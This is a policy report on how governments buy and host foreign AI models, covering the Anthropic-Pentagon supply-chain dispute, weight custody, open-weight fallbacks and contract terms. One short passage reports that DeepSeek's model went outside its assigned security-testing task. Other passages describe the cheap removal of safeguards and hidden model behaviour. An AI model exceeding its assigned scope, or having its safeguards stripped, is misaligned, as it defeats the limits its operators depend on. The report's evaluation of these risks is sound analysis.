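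A government that copies the clause should also say which country's law it means, because an American supplier could reasonably read "lawful" as lawful in the United States. A ministry in another country needs the contract to refer to that country's law, including its treaty obligations.

### The developer's usage policy

If the government accepts the developer's usage policy, the developer decides the hard cases and can forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic defended this arrangement by citing reliability and gaps in the law.

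On reliability, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based the bans on what it knew about how its models behave and fail. He did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. This is a good argument about a particular generation of models. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it has tested weapons for decades, and that a ban justified by unreliability should end once a model passes an agreed test. A drafter could write such a limit, which might have been a better basis for compromise than either side's final position.

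Anthropic argued that surveillance rules predate AI. A model can combine scattered records on millions of people, and it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic was probably right that the law has a gap, but it's harder to say why a company should fill it. Rosen's objection that contract terms can't replace proper rules on military AI is stronger when the developer is foreign, because the buyer's voters have no influence over the developer or the legislature that regulates it.

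A usage policy can fail because the developer can't enforce it inside a closed military network, or because people disagree about what it says. On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet RedState, which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had permitted. Michael and RedState may have been referring to different versions of the terms. If a senior official and a sympathetic news site disagree about what a policy forbids, officers using the model are unlikely to know.

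### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use the company's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. Two of these seem to be the same limits that Anthropic lost its contract over.

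The wording explains much of the difference. The passages that OpenAI published tie its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit does not apply where none of them requires it. Anthropic wanted bans that applied even to lawful uses. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The word "intentionally" weakens this ban considerably, because Anthropic was partly worried about unintended surveillance.

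OpenAI relies more on technical control. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety features, and keep security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded a risk score for each request but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

OpenAI has weaker contract terms than Anthropic asked for, but probably a greater practical ability to stop a use it objects to. That ability matters only if OpenAI would use it against a very large customer. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but outsiders can't easily check whether he was wrong, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

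The comparison is also awkward for the Pentagon, which said it could not accept a private company's veto over operations and then signed with a company that runs its own filters on the service. A buyer mainly worried about a model stopping mid-task should prefer Anthropic's arrangement, where the bans were strict but the company could not shut the model off.

### Limits in statute

A legislature can decide the hard cases it foresees and leave the rest to the courts. The main advantage of a statute is that it applies to every model the government uses, whether supplied by an American company, downloaded from a Chinese one or built by a domestic firm. The limits therefore stay in place when the supplier changes, and no foreign government can renegotiate them.

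Most statutes ban certain things and permit everything else, so a use the statute doesn't mention is allowed, as it would be under an any-lawful-use clause. For a few dangerous uses, the legislature can reverse this default by requiring express authorisation before any agency starts. Bulk analysis of residents' data is an obvious candidate, since the technology has changed faster than the law.

Statutes are slow, and they often exempt the users they most need to cover. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption is limited to exclusive use, if an army and a welfare office share a dual-use system, the Act still applies to the welfare office's use.

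Secrecy makes statutory limits on military and intelligence use hard to enforce, because someone whom a classified system has wrongly put under surveillance will usually never find out and so can't sue. Such a statute may have little effect unless an inspector or a parliamentary committee has access to the records. It also can't make a foreign developer supply a model for a use that the developer's own policy forbids.

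### Separate civilian and military products

The government can also buy two products, with strict terms for civilian offices and looser ones for the armed forces. Claude Gov worked this way for a year. Each product's terms apply where the law has no rule. Most of the hard cases are about who gets which product.

The public health agency had this problem in 2025. It had the commercial model because it is a civilian body, but its scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to adjust the arrangement, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A coastguard or a police cyber unit could easily run into the same problem. An army payroll office, by contrast, doesn't need a model that will help with offensive hacking. Access should therefore depend on the task rather than the ministry.

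Separate products may share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, and then a flaw in one is probably a flaw in both. A developer may also decline to maintain a special version for a mid-sized country. That country can still negotiate separate terms for the same product, which is cheaper but depends more on staff following the rules.

No single option is good enough for a government that buys from abroad. The best combination is probably a short statute covering the most serious uses, separate terms for civilian and military users, and a clause permitting any other use that is lawful under the buyer's own law. The developer's usage policy is then an extra safeguard that the government should welcome but not rely on.

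### The two court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it could have let the company's contract lapse. This raised the question of whether a supplier becomes a security threat by refusing a contract term. There were two designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts, which ruled differently.

Lin ruled on the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law Congress passed because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August 2026 she held that this wording describes covert hostile acts, and that a company arguing openly about contract terms is not an adversary.

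She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It never explained why less drastic measures wouldn't work. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar military suppliers from all dealings with the company.

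Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges said they did not want to manage how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

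Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly reports that Henderson argued Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk; she argued that it did not.

The judges disagreed about what "manipulate" means. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the hostile acts listed before it. On that reading, secretly planting a flaw is manipulation, but openly building a product with known limits is not.

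The majority preferred an ordinary dictionary meaning. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the court as reading the phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control". By this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held them irrelevant. He also saw no conflict with Lin's reading of the older law, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility and "any person" does not.

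The majority took the Pentagon's fear of refusals seriously. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He reasoned that Anthropic had shown it was willing to enforce its contract terms and could do so by training them into the model.

Henderson answered that Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. According to National Law Review, that reading might, for example, qualify a company as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off an online service for non-payment or if it sends out software updates.

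The government can point out that fitting the definition is not enough for a designation. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court allowed Hegseth to choose a complete break over a system-by-system review of how the Pentagon used Claude. If that choice is enough to show that no milder measure was reasonably available, the requirement probably won't restrain a determined secretary much.

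The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Both courts inferred its motive from its willingness to keep dealing with Anthropic. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing a critic, and she treated Michael's friendly email of 4 March as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext. The appeals court thought the Pentagon was reacting to a refused contract term, partly because it had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy.

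On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, through either the same three judges or the full court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the company's reading with the legislative record, which he thinks is a better guide than a dictionary to the threats Congress had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

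The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Whoever loses can then ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work its contractors do for it. The appeals ruling doesn't stop civilian agencies from using Claude, or contractors from using it for other customers.

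### What a foreign buyer learns

The bans at the centre of the dispute mostly protected Americans. Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans, but the same policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis. OpenAI's extra sentence covers US persons. A foreign government buying an American model that can't be used for mass surveillance should check whose citizens the rule protects. If it protects only Americans, the buyer's own law has to protect everyone else from the buyer's use of the model, and nothing in the buyer's contract will limit what the Pentagon does with its own copy.

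Other parties may also renegotiate the terms a buyer relies on. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was an agreement with the companies that supply the Pentagon, some of which also supply allied armies. The British defence ministry, which gets Claude mainly through Palantir, took no part in the talks between Michael and Amodei. A government in this position should find out which limits are in its own contract and which come from an agreement between other parties.

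The Pentagon's ban on Claude can also apply to foreign companies. It bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, and nothing suggests that a German or Korean firm with a Pentagon contract is exempt. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether because they can't tell whether the ban covers shared systems such as accounting software. Some suppliers to a defence ministry that has standardised on Claude might then be unable to use it.

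If the appeals ruling stands, it may also influence how developers build their models. An American company that trains refusals into a model now risks a designation from the Pentagon. It could respond by training fewer refusals into its government version, or by putting its limits in contracts instead of the weights. Neither change has to affect foreign customers. But a company that sells one set of weights to every government has a reason to build it the way the Pentagon wants and to be wary when a European ministry asks for stricter refusals.

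Buyers can also take some reassurance that a developer can hold to its limits under great pressure from its own government and survive. Anthropic kept its two bans even though it estimated that the designations could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and it still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. But a mid-sized country that asks Anthropic to relax a ban will probably be refused, since the Pentagon had far more to offer and to threaten.

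### Sorting six uses

A government can set this out in a table that lists each use, who may carry it out, and where the limit comes from. The example below is for a fictional mid-sized ally that buys an American model for its civil service and armed forces.

| Use | Permitted user | Limit | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | All departments | No classified text on the civilian service; a qualified translator checks anything with legal effect | Civil service rules |
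| Assessing benefit claims | Welfare ministry | The model may summarise a file and flag missing papers; an official makes and signs the decision | Statute |
| Finding flaws in computer networks | National cyber agency; army cyber unit | Only networks that the state owns or has permission to test | Computer misuse law; separate contract terms that open the blocked functions to these two users |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Intelligence services | An analyst checks each claim against the original material before a report leaves the unit | Intelligence statute; agency orders |
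| Searching bulk data on residents | Police and security service | A judge's warrant for each investigation, including for data the state has bought | Statute that forbids the use without express authorisation |
| Targeting | Armed forces | The model may sort and compare information; a named commander approves each strike | Statute for the human decision; military orders for the procedure |

Limits that guard against more serious harm should be harder to change. A permanent secretary can revise the translation rule in an afternoon, which is acceptable because people usually notice a bad translation and can correct it. People whose data the security service has searched may never find out, so the limit on that use should be set by statute, with an inspector who can see the records.

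The table doesn't list the developer's usage policy as the source of any limit, because the government wants each limit to hold even if the developer drops its own. Officials should still compare every row with the policy before signing. The cyber row is the most likely to cause trouble because a developer may block this work for ordinary customers. The two units would then need special access, which the developer or its government could later withdraw.

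The table should classify even seemingly harmless tasks, such as translation, by what the output is for. If an army unit uses the civilian service to translate intercepted messages and then picks targets from the results, the targeting row applies, including the commander's approval. The table should also name who decides when two rows seem to fit, because otherwise whoever is using the model that day will decide.

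## Choosing where the model runs and who holds its weights

Rules on how a model may be used bind a government's own staff, but they don't stop a developer from changing the model or a foreign state from ordering its withdrawal. Protection against either depends mostly on whose machines run the model and who holds a copy of its weights.

A government can choose from five arrangements. A ministry can call the developer's own service over the internet, or reach the same model through a foreign cloud company with a data centre in the ministry's country. It can license the weights and run them on government machines, or download an open-weight model and run that there. It can also use a model trained by a domestic firm or institute.

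| Arrangement | Who can change the safety features | Who can cut the service | Who can see the data | Cost | Distance behind the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, at any time | The developer and its government | The developer; its government, with a legal order | Fees for use | None |
| Foreign company's cloud in the buyer's country | The developer and the cloud company | Both companies and their governments | The cloud company, sometimes the developer; their governments, with a legal order | Fees for use, often with a premium for local hosting | Little or none |
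| Licensed weights on government machines | The developer, through new versions that the buyer chooses to install | Nobody at once, unless the copy needs a licence key; the developer can stop updates | The buyer | Licence, hardware and staff | Grows between updates |
| Open-weight model on government machines | The buyer | Nobody, for a stored copy | The buyer | Hardware and staff | About four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026 |
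| Domestically trained model | The domestic developer, under the buyer's law | The domestic developer and whoever hosts the model | The domestic developer or the host | Training, hardware and staff | Usually the furthest |

A government that runs a model itself also takes over the monitoring, and a small agency may well do it worse than the developer did.

### Hosted models and the local cloud

A ministry that uses the developer's own service gets the newest model without buying hardware, but has almost no say over changes to it. Getting the same model through a large cloud company was no safer in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the export order bound Anthropic as the supplier, regardless of whose servers ran the models.

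A cloud contract can still help in more ordinary ways. The cloud company may agree to keep prompts in the country and not share them with the developer. Cloud companies also often sell several developers' models through one account, which makes it easier to switch models.

A local data centre is still subject to American law if an American company runs it. Congress made this explicit for data in 2018 when it passed the CLOUD Act, while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they keep it. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process, and the company can object in court. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether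 he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said under oath that he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

Encryption protects stored files well if only the buyer has the keys, but it protects a running model less well because the machine has to decrypt a question to answer it. Some newer chips reduce this exposure by keeping the data encrypted everywhere outside the processor, but the buyer then has to trust the chip maker and check that the cloud company has set the system up properly.

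Sanctions can interrupt a service too. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Both statements may be true, so an official whom another government sanctions personally could lose access even if the institution keeps its service.

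### Europe's grades for cloud services

The European Commission has tried to measure this kind of exposure. It published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a tender worth up to €180 million, which was to supply cloud services to EU institutions. The framework has five levels:

- **Level 0:** companies outside the EU control the service under foreign law.
- **Level 1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce in practice.
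- **Level 2:** EU law is enforceable, though the service still depends on foreign companies in important ways.
- **Level 3:** foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **Level 4:** the service is under complete EU control and has no critical foreign dependency.

Under the framework, the buyer sets a minimum level for each of eight objectives, rejects any bid that falls below any of them, and ranks the rest by a weighted score. Supply chain counts for a fifth of that score and legal jurisdiction for only a tenth, so a bid that meets the minimums can make up for weak legal protection with high scores on other objectives, such as environmental sustainability. A ministry that borrows the framework should focus more on where it sets the minimums than on the final score.

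France's national standard, SecNumCloud, is stricter on ownership, capping the share of a provider that non-European investors may hold. S3NS, a Thales-controlled company that sells Google's cloud technology, qualified in December 2025. That arrangement should protect data from a US order much better than an American company's own data centre in Paris would. But S3NS still needs Google's software updates, which a US export order could stop.

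These grades apply to the cloud, so a buyer can learn little from them about a foreign model running on it. If the developer still controls access to its model, an export order can remove the model from a level 4 cloud as easily as from any other.

Government-owned data centres have a similar problem with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because US officials fear that some would end up in China. The rule exempts qualifying users with American headquarters. A ministry in Brasília may therefore need US permission to get chips for its own data centre, while a qualifying American cloud company in the same city doesn't. Chips already in place keep working, so the risk is mostly to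 expansion and replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which concluded that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

### Licensed weights on government machines

Some developers will deliver a closed model for the customer to run. The Pentagon has Claude under this arrangement, so Anthropic can't shut it off there, and Google sells a version of its Gemini models for data centres with no outside connection. A foreign ministry with the same arrangement could have kept using its model through the June withdrawal, at least for a while.

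Holding a copy of the weights protects a ministry less if the copy needs a licence key that the developer renews every year, or if the developer has encrypted the weights so that they run only on approved machines. A buyer should check for such restrictions. The ministry usually can't retrain the model, so if the model refuses legitimate work, the developer has to fix it.

Export law can also affect a copy that has already left the United States. The June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Under such an order, a government that had licensed a model for its tax office might need US permission to give the copy to its army. Updates would stop, and the developer's engineers might stop helping too. It is much less clear that Washington could make a foreign government delete a model it was already running.

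Developers are understandably reluctant to let governments hold copies of the weights. Anyone who steals a copy gets the whole product, so a developer has to trust the security of every government that holds one. A mid-sized country may find that no leading developer will offer it a copy at a price it can afford.

### What a downloaded model gives the buyer

An open-weight model avoids most of that negotiation, since nobody can remotely alter or recall a downloaded copy. The ministry can record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and use it later to check that nobody has tampered with them.

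Storing a model is far cheaper than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common level of compression, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. That equipment would probably cost several million dollars, and the ministry would also have to pay for power, staff and spare capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many offices could use a much smaller model on much less hardware.

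The safety features are the harder problem, because a hosted service usually has classifiers, account checks and staff who look for abuse, and none of these comes with the download. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists what an organisation has to supply when it runs an open-weight model itself, including access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing. The organisation can start with a published classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard, but someone still has to decide what it should block in each office and check whether it does.

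Trained refusals come with the weights, but removing them is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A government might want to do this for its own cyber unit, but a contractor or a disgruntled employee with a copy could do it too, and the changed model might look normal to the next user. The ministry should therefore guard its approved copy as it would any other sensitive software, even though the original is free to download.

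### How good the fallback is

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

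The evaluators also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

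The comparison has several limits. The evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with cyberattacks from them than the scores suggest. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also did not measure how well K3 does a ministry's routine work, such as translating a letter or summarising a tax file.

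Other tests put the gap at several months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, estimated that recent open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also found the open-weight models cheap to use: at the developers' advertised prices, a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

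Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August, after delaying the release of the weights by two weeks for safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The official US estimate put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. The security firm Irregular found a much wider gap with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Open-weight models probably keep up better on short, well-defined tasks than on long ones, and AISI saw a hint of the same pattern in its results.

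In a November test, two open-weight models came out ahead at finding flaws in web applications. The security firm A Security built the applications and planted the flaws itself, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test included no Anthropic models. DeepSeek's model also went outside its assigned task more often than the others, which matters to a cyber agency that has legal permission to test only some networks.

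This is mostly good news for a government looking for a fallback, because an open-weight model is now a real substitute, at least for work that resembles these tests. But criminals and hostile states can download the same model, and an army that has lost access to the best closed models may face better-equipped attackers.

### Whether the next open model will arrive

A stored copy of a model becomes outdated, and the Chinese government may make newer versions harder to obtain. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights and other core technology of large AI models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the rule would apply to a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. Technology that a developer has already made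 public would be exempt. The rule was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), though exporters already have to register.

Under the draft, using a restricted model through its developer's online service would need no licence, but deploying one on infrastructure outside China would. This should worry foreign governments, because a defence ministry wants to deploy the model on infrastructure that keeps its data at home. However, China says it may give automatic approval in some cases, including for open-source technology, so the rule could be fairly mild. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four Chinese models above the 2-trillion mark, including Kimi K3, and predicts that several other developers will cross it with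 their next releases.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. Those cuts seem sensible and are similar to what American developers do, but they may make the newest open-weight model less useful to a cyber unit than an older copy.

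The United States has restricted Chinese models mainly in its own government's systems. Orders exclude DeepSeek from civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence services under the same 2018 supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the order for civilian agencies cites data stored on Chinese servers and Beijing's power to demand it. Those are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own online service, but they hardly apply to a copy running on a closed network. The order covers both, and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that it also covers products other companies have built with DeepSeek's models.

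As of mid-October, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November the House committees recommended keeping all Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, as part of a list of 12 proposals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such restrictions would not directly bind a foreign ministry, but like the Pentagon's ban on Claude, they could still cause problems for an ally through shared suppliers, or where its officers share systems with American forces.

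The House committees have a stronger argument about hidden behaviour. They warn that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and that companies adapt and rename models until their origins are hard to trace. Running a copy offline stops it from sending data to Beijing, but doesn't show whether it writes slightly less secure code on certain subjects. Tests for hidden changes can catch some of this behaviour. A government can also choose an American or European open-weight model, though the committees concede that the United States has none that competes on both price and performance.

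Woodward and Rogoyski advise treating any open model's availability as something that policy can change, and keeping lawfully obtained weights in local storage along with enough computing power to run them. That seems right, and storing the weights costs very little. A government should also read the licence before downloading a model, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

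### A domestically trained model

The developer of a domestic model is subject to the buyer's courts and legislature. France's armed forces ministry has this option with the French company Mistral, whose models it can run on French infrastructure. Most countries have no equivalent company and cannot afford to train a leading model themselves.

Many "national" models are foreign open-weight models that a local institute has trained further on its own language and data. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs under $10 million per model. The expense may be worthwhile because the big developers neglect many languages. But the resulting model can retain the base model's refusals and political leanings, and the institute will need a new base model every year or so to keep up.

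### Keeping the model replaceable

A government can use several of these arrangements at once if its own software sits between the models and its staff. Wei and Shu propose such a design for armed forces. The state would own the software that chooses a model for each task, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval. Suppliers would provide the models, which the state could replace. Wei and Shu call the aim "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state keeps authority over the whole process even when it buys the analysis.

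Suppose an analyst wants a summary of a night's intercepted shipping messages. The government's software labels the messages with their source and reliability, then picks a model approved for their level of secrecy. The model returns its summary in a standard format. The software checks the summary against the rules for that use and sends doubtful or high-stakes cases to a second analyst. It also records the model, its version, the prompt and any human changes. The model's output can't start an operation by itself, and if someone later proposes a strike based partly on the summary, a named commander has to approve it.

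The standard format makes it possible to replace the model, because the rest of the system doesn't depend on how one company's model arranges its answers. It may also help allies, since two armies could use different models and still exchange results if they agreed on how to record sources, rules and approvals.

Wei and Shu's design is untested, and they withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so their paper does not show how much the extra software would cost or how much it would slow an analyst down. The general approach has some official support. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 memorandum in which the US president told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

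Even a well-built software layer can't improve the models behind it. If every good model refuses a task, the layer can only pass the task from one refusing model to the next. It also can't detect what a model has left out, so a summary that omits the most important message will look complete in the log, and the analyst may approve it. The layer doesn't help much if all the models come from companies under one state's law, since a single order could remove them together.

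Replacing a model will probably be harder than it looks in the diagram. Staff write instructions to suit one model, and an agent that uses many tools over a long task doesn't produce a neat answer in a standard format. Each substitute needs its own testing, and the government can only find out how long a switch takes by running fallback drills. It also has to own the routing layer in practice. If a foreign contractor supplies and maintains the routing software, as Palantir might for an army that already gets its models through the company, the government has only shifted its dependence from the model's supplier to that contractor.

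### Three workloads

**Public enquiries.** A closed model on a foreign company's local cloud is the best choice for answering questions about passports, benefits or school places. Most of the information is public, and the developer maintains safety features that a small office would struggle to copy, which matters when someone in distress writes to a government chatbot. Paying by use also makes sense because demand varies widely. People will volunteer personal details, so the office should remove names and identity numbers before the text reaches the model. If the service disappears, people can use a smaller open-weight model or the telephone line, which would be inconvenient but tolerable for a few weeks.

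**Tax fraud.** An open-weight model on government machines fits this work better. Tax records cover almost everyone in the country, and a foreign order for the data would be much worse than a slightly weaker model. The work is mostly comparing documents, summarising files and flagging odd patterns for an investigator, which probably doesn't require the newest system. Keeping the model version fixed also helps the tax authority treat similar cases alike and show a court which model flagged a taxpayer. Much of the work can run overnight, so the hardware can be modest. The authority has to supply its own controls against misuse, above all by staff who look up their neighbours.

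For military intelligence, the first choice is a licensed closed model on a disconnected network, with an open-weight model ready on the same machines and government-owned software in front of both. Analysts need strong models for long and ambiguous work, their material can't go to anyone else's servers, and a shutdown during a crisis could lead to deaths. The licensed model gives them most of the quality, and the open-weight model can take over if updates stop or the licence ends. An army that works closely with American forces should ask which open-weight models those forces would accept on shared systems before it builds anything on DeepSeek. If no developer will hand over its weights, the open-weight model becomes the main one, and analysts can use a hosted service only for unclassified material.

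## Writing contract terms on changes to safety features

A government that runs its own copy of a model can decide when to install a new version. Other buyers need their contracts to give them that control, and ordinary software terms give them little. Those terms usually let the supplier improve the product at any time, and a developer may sincerely consider a stricter classifier an improvement.

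### What existing purchasing terms cover

The most detailed public terms come from the United States. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers how civilian agencies buy AI. It calls for contract terms that bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, help agencies switch suppliers, and require suppliers to notify agencies before adding new AI features. It includes a preference for AI made in the United States but doesn't address changes a supplier makes to a model on another government's orders.

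A second memorandum, M-26-04, has also applied since December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that suppliers must tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a language model. This requirement doesn't cover the Pentagon's national security systems, where an unnoticed change could do the most harm.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has gone further by drafting its own clause. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But it didn't require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier would have had to set aside its usage policy,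 and probably some of its classifiers, but the model's trained refusals would have stayed in place.

The March draft also allowed only "American AI Systems" and banned components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. An industry group called this "overly broad, ill-defined, and unlikely to be technically feasible", as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The objection seems fair, since almost every AI product includes open-source software written by people in many countries.

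GSA dropped the ban in June and limited the licence to the work described in each contract. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the agency also asked the public whether the clause adequately addressed foreign control that could "covertly affect" government data or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. A state that depends on American suppliers could ask the same question about them.

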